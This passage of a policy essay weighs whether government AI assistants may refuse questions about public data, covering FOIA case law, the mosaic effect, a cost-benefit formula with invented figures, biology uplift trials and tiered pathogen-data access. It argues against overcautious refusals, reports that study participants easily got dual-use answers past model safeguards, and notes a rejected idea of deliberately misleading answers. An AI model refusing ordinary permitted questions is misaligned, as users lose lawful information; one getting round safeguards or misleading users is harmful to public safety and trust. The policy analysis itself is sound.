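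The D.C. Circuit held that the agency did not have to provide Aguiar's maps, because it would have had to create them, which would have required editorial judgment. The court also held that FOIA duties do not generally vary with the requester's needs. These holdings defeat the burden argument as a reading of FOIA. But the judges left open what happens when an agency stores data in one form and normally views them in another. If the survey's own staff came to read the arsenic table mainly through a chatbot, a requester might try to rely on that open question. The case would still be difficult, because nearly every sentence a model writes involves editorial choices.

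An assistant often turns a question into a query, fetches the rows and adds a paragraph of commentary, all in one reply. A person who files a FOIA request has a good claim to the rows but almost none to the commentary.

In GOV.UK Chat, the model drafts an answer and a second check decides whether the user sees it. If an American agency used the same design and saved the blocked drafts, they would be existing records under FOIA, so the agency could not rely on *Sears* and would need an exemption to withhold them. FOIA does not, however, require an agency to save the drafts. The system prompt and any list of forbidden topics that the agency holds would probably be records too, so FOIA may be more useful for finding out why an assistant refused than for getting it to answer. FOIA would not cover the vendor's training records unless the agency had obtained them.

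### When the dataset is still online

Even if the homeowner asks only for existing rows, the claim also requires that the survey withheld them. *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) at first seems to favor the homeowner. Tax Analysts, a publisher, asked the department for copies of the federal court tax decisions the department had received. The department refused, saying the decisions were already publicly available from the courts.

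The U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency improperly withholds documents when it refuses to release them because they are available elsewhere. The Freedom of Information Act's nine exemptions are exclusive, and none covers such documents. Congress did not expect agencies to meet their duties by sending people on "scavenger expeditions throughout the Nation." By this logic, a vendor's filter could never justify withholding, since it is not an exemption.

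But the Court distinguished between an outside source and the agency's own publication. Once an agency has published or posted records as FOIA requires, nobody can accuse it of withholding them, so the survey's best defence is that the table is on its own website.

That protection applies to the kinds of record that FOIA obliges agencies to publish or post. It might not cover a dataset that an agency posted only because of the OPEN Government Data Act. Someone could then still file a FOIA request for a copy, but they would receive the same file that was already on the website. A question typed into a chatbot doesn't normally count as a FOIA request, because requesters have to follow the agency's published procedure. So while the dataset remains online, a refusal by the assistant is almost certainly not withholding under FOIA.

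If a refusal did count, the agency could not easily blame its vendor. The Supreme Court once excused an agency that withheld records without an exemption, but only because another court had forbidden their release. In *Tax Analysts*, the Court called that decision a slight departure and declined to extend it. Moving the data to a contractor's servers would not help either. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Records Subject to FOIA* explains that FOIA also covers records a contractor maintains for an agency as part of records management. FOIA would not cover a refusal by an outside company's own chatbot, because it does not apply to private companies.

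### When the assistant replaces the portal

An agency is in a much weaker position if it takes the dataset down and leaves only the chatbot. According to Barczewski (2024), in *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, agencies must print some documents in the Federal Register, post others online without waiting for a request, and release the rest when someone asks. The documents they must post online include final decisions in cases, certain staff manuals and frequently requested records.

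Agencies must make the documents in this second group "available for public inspection in an electronic format." A chatbot that quotes some rows of a table, paraphrases others and declines to discuss the rest would hardly meet that standard, because the public could not inspect the table.

Similarly, the inspection service reposted some of the animal welfare records but said it would publish quarterly statistical summaries instead of warning letters, settlements and complaints. The summaries were no substitute for the records. Before the removal, the head of one of the groups used to look for new records as often as ten times a day. A new record often led to a press release and an enforcement action by the next day.

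The Ninth Circuit ruled that judges can order an agency to post such records for everyone. It did not decide whether the service had to restore these records, and it left the trial court to consider whether the groups had first done enough to resolve the matter with the agency. Courthouse News reported that the decision conflicted with a 2017 D.C. Circuit ruling that a court can order disclosure only to the person who asked. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *N.Y. Legal Assistance Grp. v. BIA*. Campaigners still bring such claims. In April the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) issued an order in another suit against the Department of Agriculture, which includes a claim that the department should have posted documents without waiting for a request.

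The remedy depends on where a person sues. In California or New York, a judge could order the agency to put a frequently requested dataset back online. In Washington, D.C., the person could get a copy but could not make the agency restore the dataset for everyone. None of these rulings would require the chatbot to discuss the data.

### When a refusal hides the data

Suppose instead that the survey's chatbot tells the homeowner that the survey has no data on arsenic. This is worse than an open refusal, because the homeowner then has no reason to keep looking and is unlikely to file a request. Courts allow an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that it holds a record only where an exemption protects the fact of the record's existence, and no exemption could do that for a dataset in a public catalogue.

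Even so, the chatbot's reply would probably not breach FOIA if the table and its catalogue entry were still online. The agency would have given false information about a record, which is a serious failure, but it would not have withheld the record.

The agency faces more legal risk when its own FOIA staff search with an assistant. FOIA requires reasonable efforts to search for requested records, and its definition of a search includes automated review. If a health agency's assistant skips every document that mentions anthrax, the FOIA office may tell a requester that it found nothing when the records exist. The agency would then have failed to produce them without citing an exemption. The Supreme Court noted in *Tax Analysts* that a requester may be able to claim improper withholding when an agency responds inadequately, even without an outright refusal. This is the clearest way for a guardrail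 to cause a breach of FOIA, though it mostly concerns records that the agency has not yet published.

### The library comparison

One reply to all four arguments is that a library may hold a book without having to explain it. FOIA largely works this way, and *Sears* and *Aguiar* rest on much the same idea. An agency with no chatbot has not wronged anyone, and it would be odd if building one created an unlimited duty to teach.

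The comparison with a librarian does less to justify an assistant that will not even locate the data. A librarian who declines to explain a chemistry textbook will still say which shelf it is on. A chatbot that says only that it cannot help with questions about poisons neither explains the table nor tells the homeowner where to find it. NASA's dataset search agent, which finds data without assessing them, is much more like the librarian.

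Some agencies also have broader duties than a library. NASA has had a duty to spread information about its work since its founding. That duty is hard to reconcile with an assistant that routinely refuses to discuss published results, although it leaves NASA room to decline some explanations.

The comparison therefore supports a narrower rule than a full duty to answer. An assistant may decline to interpret a published dataset, but it should confirm that the dataset exists and link to it. The full duty would have to come from outside FOIA, through agency policy, a new statute or a contract term such as the ban on refusals that the General Services Administration has drafted.

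## The case for withholding answers built from public data

Some people want agency assistants to withhold certain answers even when the underlying data is public. They accept that an agency may publish thousands of individually harmless facts, but they argue that finding, combining and explaining those facts can add a risk that the facts alone do not carry. On this view, an agency that has published a dataset still has to decide which answers its assistant should build from it.

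### How an answer can be riskier than its sources

Suppose a utility's maps, a state's inspection reports and a town's council minutes each describe part of a water treatment works. A patient reader could already work out where the plant is most vulnerable, but few people would know which documents to look for or how to read them. An assistant could find, combine and explain the documents in one reply. It removes most of the labour that used to limit the mosaic effect, in which separate records reveal more together than they do alone.

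M-25-05 has no procedure for new combinations of data already online, so an agency worried about them has to find its own remedy. It could take the files down, but having its AI assistant refuse to combine them is less restrictive because everyone can still open the files.

Besides the mosaic effect, an assistant can add risk by explaining a single document. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help somebody who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. A capable model might pick out the reliable sources, supply know-how that people rarely write down, and analyse data on the spot.

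Combining public information can also undo an earlier decision to withhold something. Some developers of AI tools for biology publish only part of their methods, in some cases to limit misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such tools from the limited public information. If they can, withholding the rest may protect very little.

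### The rap sheet ruling

The leading American case on compilations of public facts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). It concerned rap sheets, the FBI's summaries of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences. The FBI had rap sheets on more than 24 million people and normally kept each one until the person turned 80.

A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three of the men after they died but refused to release Charles Medico's. The lawsuit began in 1979, according to the Reporters Committee, and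 lasted ten years.

The journalists wanted only the entries already in the public record. The appeals court thought Medico had little privacy left to protect, because anyone can usually read about an arrest or a conviction in a court file. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice John Paul Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that somebody might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information."

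The government argued that Medico stood to lose his *practical obscurity*, the protection a person has when facts about them are public but hard to gather. The Court found several signs that the law valued this protection. The government had spent money assembling the rap sheets, which would have been unnecessary if their contents were freely available. Forty-seven states placed substantial restrictions on access to such summaries, even though the individual events were public. A computer could also preserve facts that people would otherwise have forgotten. The justices also cited an earlier case in which they had recognised a privacy interest in Air Force cadets' disciplinary summaries, even though the academy had once pinned them to 40 noticeboards.

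The Court then weighed this interest against the public interest in release, which it defined narrowly as FOIA's purpose of showing citizens "what their government is up to". A private citizen's rap sheet reveals nothing about how the FBI behaves, so the balance would always favor withholding, and the government could withhold such rap sheets as a category without examining each one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the decision a "strikingly broad victory for the Government."

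### How far the ruling carries over to security

The Court's point about compilations applies to security as well as privacy. A summary of a water system's weaknesses differs from the scattered documents it draws on much as a rap sheet differs from individual court files.

The legal rule applies poorly to data about treatment works or viruses because it rests on the part of Exemption 7 that protects personal privacy in law enforcement records. Stevens also conceded that in many contexts the difficulty of finding information is no reason to exempt it. *Milner*, the case about the Navy's explosives maps, makes extending the rule even harder because the Court refused to stretch an exemption to cover dangerous material.

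The public interest differs too. People can use pollution readings to check whether regulators are doing their jobs, and the Court said FOIA was meant to allow that kind of scrutiny.

Open data also has less obscurity to protect, because an agency's dataset is already a public compilation, whereas the FBI had never published Medico's rap sheet. The analogy is reasonable for an answer that draws on half a dozen scattered sources but weak for one that explains a single table on the agency's website.

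The ruling also does not support trusted access, because the Court held that a requester's identity has no bearing on the merits of a FOIA request. A reporter, a neighbour and a prospective employer all have the same claim to a record.

An agency may not need *Reporters Committee* as legal authority, since a chatbot's refusal almost certainly doesn't count as withholding while the dataset stays online. The ruling is more useful as a reason for a policy, because the justices took seriously the idea that gathering public facts in one place can cause harm. Whether that harm is large enough to justify refusing people is a quantitative question.

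### Comparing expected harms

One way to approach that question is to compare the harm an agency should expect if its assistant answers a certain kind of question with the harm it should expect if the assistant does not. The comparison needs seven quantities:

- *M* is the number of people a year who ask with harmful intent.
- *p₀* is the chance that one of them succeeds using every other source available, including the published file.
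- *p₁* is the chance that the same person succeeds with the assistant's help as well.
- *H* is the harm from one success, expressed in money.
- *c* is the share of these people whom a refusal policy would stop from getting help.
- *R* is the number of legitimate users a year whom the policy would also refuse.
- *b* is what each of those legitimate users loses, on average, by having to look elsewhere.

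Without the assistant's help, the expected harm is M × p₀ × H. With it, the figure is M × p₁ × H. Refusals prevent a share *c* of the difference, so withholding is worthwhile if

c × M × (p₁ − p₀) × H > R × b.

Uplift is the gap between p₁ and p₀. Researchers often report it as a ratio instead, in which case an uplift of 4 means that p₁ is four times p₀.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two people a year ask a health agency's chatbot about a dangerous pathogen with harmful intent. Without the chatbot, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and a success would cause $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $200,000 a year. If the chatbot makes success four times as likely, the expected harm rises to $800,000, and a policy that stops 90% of harmful requests prevents $540,000 of the extra $600,000. The agency also refuses 20,000 students, doctors and worried parents, who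 lose $20 each, or $400,000 in total, so withholding comes out ahead by $140,000.

| Uplift (p₁ ÷ p₀) | Legitimate users refused | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20,000 | $540,000 | $400,000 | Withhold |
| 4 | 60,000 | $540,000 | $1,200,000 | Answer |
| 1.4 | 20,000 | $72,000 | $400,000 | Answer |
| 1.4 | 2,000 | $72,000 | $40,000 | Withhold |

The result depends heavily on uplift and on how many legitimate users the policy refuses. At an uplift of 4, the agency could refuse up to 27,000 legitimate users before the policy did more harm than good, but at 1.4 the limit falls to 3,600. Withholding can therefore do more good than harm even when uplift is small, if the filter refuses few enough legitimate users.

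The size of the possible disaster also matters. If a success caused a trillion dollars of harm, withholding would be the better choice in every row of the table, which helps explain why this debate concentrates on pandemics. But nobody has good estimates of M, p₀ or H, and an official who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any refusal. Considering uplift limits this reasoning, because if the assistant adds nothing to what people can already do, refusing prevents no harm, however terrible the outcome would be.

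The baseline, p₀, is also easy to get wrong because it depends partly on other companies' chatbots. If one of them would answer the question, the agency's own assistant adds little by answering, and its refusal mostly inconveniences honest users.

### Uplift on computer-based tasks

Researchers have measured uplift most extensively in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult computer-based biology problems. One group could use the internet and several leading models from mid-2025. The comparison group could use only the internet and had to avoid the AI summaries in search results.

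The problems came from eight sets, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without scientific training worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with the models or without them.

Novices with the models did better on seven of the eight sets. The researchers estimated that the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so most answers were still wrong. The assisted novices also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

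The exception was the eighth set, for which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper and the novices with models did no better than the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because the paper removed the need to search the literature. If so, much of an assistant's contribution may be finding the right document, which is the service open-data advocates most want from an agency assistant. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that set and the models refused some of its questions.

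Almost 90% of the participants with access to models reported little trouble getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This is evidence that the safeguards are weak, but it also weakens the case for an agency to refuse such requests on its own, since a determined person could use a commercial chatbot instead.

The researchers suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to try another route. A public agency could hardly adopt this idea. M-25-05 requires agencies to tell users when they deliberately make published figures less accurate, and a chatbot that intentionally misled people would defeat the purpose of official data.

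### Smaller gains in the laboratory

Knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the premise that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that modelled dual-use work. They randomly assigned participants to have access to leading models, with safety classifiers switched off, or to only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

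So few people finished that the researchers also pooled the results from every task. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or well over doubled it. People with models did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

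*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The laboratory trial covered more of the steps between asking a question and getting a result, so its smaller figure is probably the better guide to p₁ ÷ p₀ in biology, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. Neither study measured anyone's chance of carrying out an attack, so neither 4.16 nor 1.4 can be used directly in the formula.

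The laboratory figure may already be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. On one task, 56 people seemed to have chosen a workable approach, and 12 of them succeeded. The review found that only 29 had actually chosen a workable approach, which raised the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to as much as 41%. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back.

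Others question how much protection inexperience ever provided. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire but argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks. A 2024 Anthropic trial with eight participants points the same way. It found no uplift from the model, but even participants without the model did surprisingly well on simple procedures. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

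The modest laboratory results give an agency less reassurance about infrastructure data than about biological data. Misusing a genome still requires a laboratory, but someone looking for the weak point in a water system may need little more than a good analysis of maps and reports.

### Esvelt and the AI developers

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that AI companies should censor a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. His comments appeared in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a New York Times report from April 2026. Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the Times transcripts of conversations about biological threats with their chatbots and Google's, but held back others that he considered too dangerous to share.

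Esvelt warns that AI-designed viruses could be misused, but he also thinks they could help treat infections (Bedford and Lopez, 2026, *AI-generated biological viruses?*). Approved access is meant to keep benefits like this available to researchers.

The companies disputed that the transcripts were dangerous. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished sharply between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. OpenAI gave a similar answer about one of its chats, and Google said its biology experts had found that the material in Gemini's chats was publicly available and harmless.

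The laboratory trial gives some support to the companies' position on novices. It provides no evidence about trained biologists, who worried several of the experts interviewed by the newspaper more. Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security American laboratory, thought that some of the logistical details could help skilled people refine a plan. Novice trials cannot show whether he is right, because a skilled person starts with a higher p₀ and needs different help.

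In practice the two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. Sanderford said that Anthropic sets aggressive refusal thresholds for biology and accepts some over-refusal. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 the company described five cases in which it had blocked worrying biological research with Claude. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* that eligible academic laboratories could apply for sponsored access to a specialised life sciences model, a partial version of what Esvelt wants. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much ordinary biology should require special access.

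Esvelt's proposal was about companies and would fit a public agency awkwardly. A health agency's legitimate users include nurses, students and people who have just received a diagnosis, few of whom would apply for approval before asking a question. If the file stayed public, the agency would also be vetting people before explaining something that anyone could download. It could avoid that mismatch by dividing the dataset itself into tiers of access. If it relied on refusals instead, its success would depend heavily on how accurately the model distinguished dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

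### Search engines and textbooks

If an assistant may refuse because it makes public facts easier to use, then search engines and textbooks seem objectionable too, since they exist for that purpose. Sceptics quoted in the New York Times report made the related point that chatbots only present information already on the internet.

The comparison of expected harms also applies to search engines and textbooks, but the numbers are different. A textbook has the same pages for every reader, so restricting it cuts off all its legitimate readers at once. An assistant can decline one question and answer the next, so a restriction need not harm legitimate users nearly as much. Unlike a textbook, it can also identify and correct a particular user's mistake. Some evidence suggests that uplift differs too. The comparison group in the computer-based study had search engines and everything they lead to,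 and still answered only about 5% of questions correctly.

This reply is becoming somewhat weaker as search engines turn into assistants. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract a toxin for an attack. A lead investigator told the New York Times that the man had sought advice from both ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, according to public reports, he had looked for information already accessible online. An agency assistant prevents very little by refusing a question that a search engine will answer.

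An agency that withholds explanations of public information could extend the practice to almost anything it knows, because a clearer index, a plain-language guide or a better map also makes public facts easier for everyone to use, including the occasional person who means harm. Scientists' dispute over the 1918 influenza sequence was narrower, since it was about whether to publish a particular piece of information.

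An agency needs more than the possibility of misuse to justify withholding answers. For a defined set of questions, it should have evidence that its assistant adds substantially to what people can already get from search engines and other chatbots, and it should estimate how many legitimate users it would turn away. Refusing some questions about dangerous pathogens might meet this test, but refusing a homeowner's question about arsenic in well water would not, since a list of the worst-affected counties gives a poisoner no useful help.

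## The case for restricting the dataset instead of the assistant

An agency could also decide whether to restrict each dataset instead of judging questions one at a time. On this view, data too dangerous for an assistant to discuss are too dangerous to post publicly, and the assistant should answer questions about everything the agency does post. A health agency would restrict access to a worrying virus dataset, while a geological survey's chatbot would answer questions about arsenic in the survey's public data.

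### One decision for every tool

When an agency restricts a file, the restriction applies to its own chatbot, outside chatbots that read its data through a connector, and a person with a spreadsheet. Refusals have to work separately in each assistant, and the agency controls only some of those assistants. Some AI tools cannot refuse at all. Biological foundation models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text and cannot recognize a user's intent, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that controls outside the model must provide most of the protection.

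A restriction also needs a legal ground that somebody can contest, but the agency may have trouble finding one. Under *Milner*, an agency cannot refuse a FOIA request for an unclassified pathogen dataset just because the data is dangerous, and FOIA does not distinguish a vetted scientist from a stranger. To set up tiered access to federally held data, the agency would probably need a new statute that qualifies under Exemption 3.

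Restrictions and refusals also differ in how much they cost and how much harm they prevent. In the invented example of the health agency, refusals prevented $540,000 of harm a year. If nobody could cause the harm without the published file, restricting it would prevent the full $800,000 expected each year. If 100 researchers a year each lost $3,000 of time applying for access, the restriction would cost $300,000, leaving a net benefit of $500,000. If copies were easy to find elsewhere, the restriction would cost the same but prevent almost no harm.

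### Biosecurity data levels

The most developed proposal of this kind, published in *Science* on 5 February 2026 by researchers in law, medicine and biosecurity, would sort biological data into five *biosecurity data levels* according to what an AI model could learn from them. A University of Virginia academic notes in a commentary, *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), that the names echo the safety levels of biological laboratories. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) set out the scheme in detail in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* and call their examples preliminary.

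| Level | Data covered | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with download logs, rate limits and checks for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity, hardware keys and watermarks |
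| 3 | Data linking the features of viruses likely to infect humans to spread, severity, immune evasion or resistance to treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains, from virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, and further monitoring inside the secure environment |

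The upper levels mostly cover *functional data*, which link a virus's genes to what the virus does. One example is a measurement of how well an antibody binds to a particular variant. Bloomfield and colleagues consider functional data more sensitive than sequences because a virus's behavior is hard to predict from its genome alone.

The secure environments for levels 3 and 4 would let approved scientists run their code on the data without removing it. They could take out only checked results, and a researcher who trained an AI model on the most hazardous material could not export the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patient records, already keeps data in place this way, but nobody has tried the approach for very large AI training runs.

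Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities, leaving little room for local judgement. The lead scientist on a project would classify its data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review that choice by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, and the rules would bind private companies as well as federal grant recipients. If Congress moved slowly, funding agencies could start with their own rules.

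The share of data affected would be small, but estimates are rough. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, put it at about 1% when he interviewed Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, for *Bioinfohazards*. He was describing data that connect pathogen sequences to dangerous properties, a description that fits levels 2 to 4 better than level 1. Level 1 would include new sequences of viruses that infect tomatoes or mushrooms, so an agriculture agency that posts them would have to start tracking who downloads them.

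### How NIH controls access to human genomes

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, already runs a controlled-access system for human genomic data to protect research participants' privacy. As NIH (2026) describes the process, a researcher applies through a database called dbGaP, explains the planned research and promises not to sell the data, pass them on or try to identify anyone. An official with authority to bind the researcher's institution must approve the application, and then a committee of federal employees decides. Access lasts a year, after which the researcher reports on progress and either renews or closes the project. NIH publishes applicants' names.

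In March 2025 the agency explained what these promises mean for AI in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. Approved users may not enter the data into a public chatbot, because that shares it with someone outside the agreement. They may train a generative model on the data if NIH has approved that use, but NIH treats the model as a product of the data. Users may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes.

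These limits exist because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them later. *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) describes NIH's restrictions on sharing and keeping models as a temporary pause and asks how to lift it safely.

NIH's rules bind whoever holds the data, whatever software they use, so NIH does not need a chatbot to recognise a dangerous question. Less sensitive versions of the data can remain open. In a draft policy from December, NIH (2025) gave an example of data that typically should not need controls: summary results, such as how common a genetic variant is in a group. An assistant could answer questions from those summaries without access to anyone's genome.

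The controls have not always worked. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office, lists types of violation that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024, including compromised servers, access by unapproved users and research beyond the approved request. NIH learned of them through progress updates, researchers who reported themselves and whistleblowers, so it may well have missed others. It has since required logging, audits and identity checks, which its repositories had to apply in full from 25 February 2026.

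The health department's inspector general reached a similar finding about All of Us, an NIH programme that the *Science* paper cites as a precedent. FedScoop reported that NIH had not ensured that the organisation running the programme's data centre limited access appropriately. The programme now offers researchers more than 535,000 whole genomes, according to NIH (2026).

Privacy is an easier basis for access tiers than danger. Officials can usually tell whether a record describes a person, and FOIA's privacy exemptions give them legal grounds to withhold it. To judge whether a dataset would help somebody design a virus, they would have to forecast what future AI models can do. A single leaked copy of the worst pathogen data could also put everyone at risk, whereas the theft of one person's genome harms that person and perhaps their relatives. An agency couldn't simply extend the NIH scheme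 to viruses, because the December draft covers only human data and would remove non-human genomes from NIH's older genomic policy.

### Leaving data out of training

Some AI developers have tried a less drastic measure. They leave dangerous material out of a model's training, but the material remains public. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA, drew on several public genome collections but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. *When biomedical discovery faces data barriers* lists a collection from the National Center for Biotechnology Information, part of NIH, among those sources.

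Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. ESM3, a protein model, became noticeably worse at virus-related tasks after its developers excluded viral proteins. These results support the idea that a model's abilities depend on its data. So does the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which says that AI tools for biology will probably continue to need large datasets.

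Excluding data from training protects less once a developer releases a model for anyone to modify. In later work, some of the proposal's authors found that a modified Evo 2 handled human viruses better than the original. The excluded sequences are also still public, so other developers can train on them. The authors see this as a reason to control new data before any developer obtains them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested exclusion more thoroughly, using language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some models, they first filtered out text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, a little over 8% of the main training documents. A more precise version passed some of the flagged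 documents to a second model to check whether they were really about the subject. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The team then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to threats but harmless in itself. Models can often guess such answers from the options alone, so the researchers dropped many of the guessable questions and added a version of the test that never showed the model the options side by side. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

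But the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. That is a serious limitation for public agencies, because many of their assistants look up documents before replying. A model that learned nothing about a dangerous dataset in training could still explain it if the agency put it in the assistant's search index.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to use this weakness. A company could leave dual-use knowledge out of its model, store it in a separate database and connect the database only for trusted users. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of what models refuse, similarly recommends that developers remove the most dangerous content from training data and have models refuse to provide it to nearly everyone. Under its proposal, verified scientists could access a second category of content with their institutions' oversight.

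The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and less capable than others of their size, and no defence the team tested stopped every attack. The blocklist was also crude, and the researchers acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. If a health agency built its chatbot on a filtered model, the chatbot might also be worse at answering questions about ordinary outbreaks, and users would get vague or mistaken answers with no refusal to alert them.

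### Copies that already exist

The data levels would apply only to newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall dangerous data once they reach the open web, and the smallpox genome is already there. An agency that has published dangerous data can leave them online, but then, on this view, its assistant must answer questions about them. Or it can take them down, as agencies have done with other data after release, and accept that copies will remain elsewhere.

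Supporters reply that the most worrying data do not exist yet. Functional data take money and skill to produce, and most of the data in the higher levels come from the United States, according to a summary of a Lawfare podcast, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. A few American institutions could therefore control much of the supply. The choice will come up soon, because in October NIH (2026) announced a project with the Department of Energy and other partners to prepare data for AI models that predict how cells respond to disease. Restricting data at the source looks sensible for unreleased datasets but does little for an agency's archive.

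### Burdens on poorer institutions

Rich universities can handle tiers most easily because they have legal offices to sign agreements, staff to manage secure systems and money for fees. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that secure environments with enough computing power for AI are expensive. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use, with user fees helping to cover its running costs. They do not say whether a laboratory in a poorer country could use the platform on the same terms.

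The NIH system gives some reason for concern. It already shuts out institutions in countries that the US government considers a security risk, including China and Cuba. AMIA (2026), an association of medical informatics specialists, urged NIH not to adopt prescriptive security standards that burden institutions with few resources. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves recount complaints that NIH's committees can take months over an application and make decisions that sometimes seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. A scientist abroad without American collaborators would presumably find all this harder.

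A well-designed managed access system could make access easier for some people. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes American biological data as highly siloed and proposes managed access as part of a framework for connecting it. Researchers who now face different requirements at each repository might prefer a single application, even a demanding one. But access would become harder for people who now download virus sequences freely, because they would have to apply.

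### Rules that lag behind the science

The tiers depend on predictions about which data will give AI models dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data matter most, but they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the tiers will need to be revised. The board could move sequences to a stricter tier, but by then many people would have copies, and the board could use the download logs only to see who had them. Pannu told Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do. She takes this as a reason to prepare for the worst, but it also means that any list of dangerous data will probably contain mistakes.

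Delay would do the most damage during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, points out that scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, researchers were studying how its spike protein binds to human cells, producing data of a kind the proposal might put in level 3 or 4. Vaccine designers used such findings before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

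Under the proposal in *Science*, expert panels would lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. An automatic rule would be safer, such as one that suspends the restrictions on a virus as soon as doctors report a cluster of human cases. The rule would also release the data when somebody might want to misuse them, but at that stage vaccines and tests would probably be worth the risk.

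### Combinations of harmless data

Restricting dangerous datasets does nothing about the mosaic effect. In comments on NIH's draft policy, AMIA objected to classifying data only by type, because the risk of identifying a research participant increasingly depends on context and on what other data people can link to a record. Likewise, an official who reviewed the documents about the water treatment works one at a time would have good reason to publish each one.

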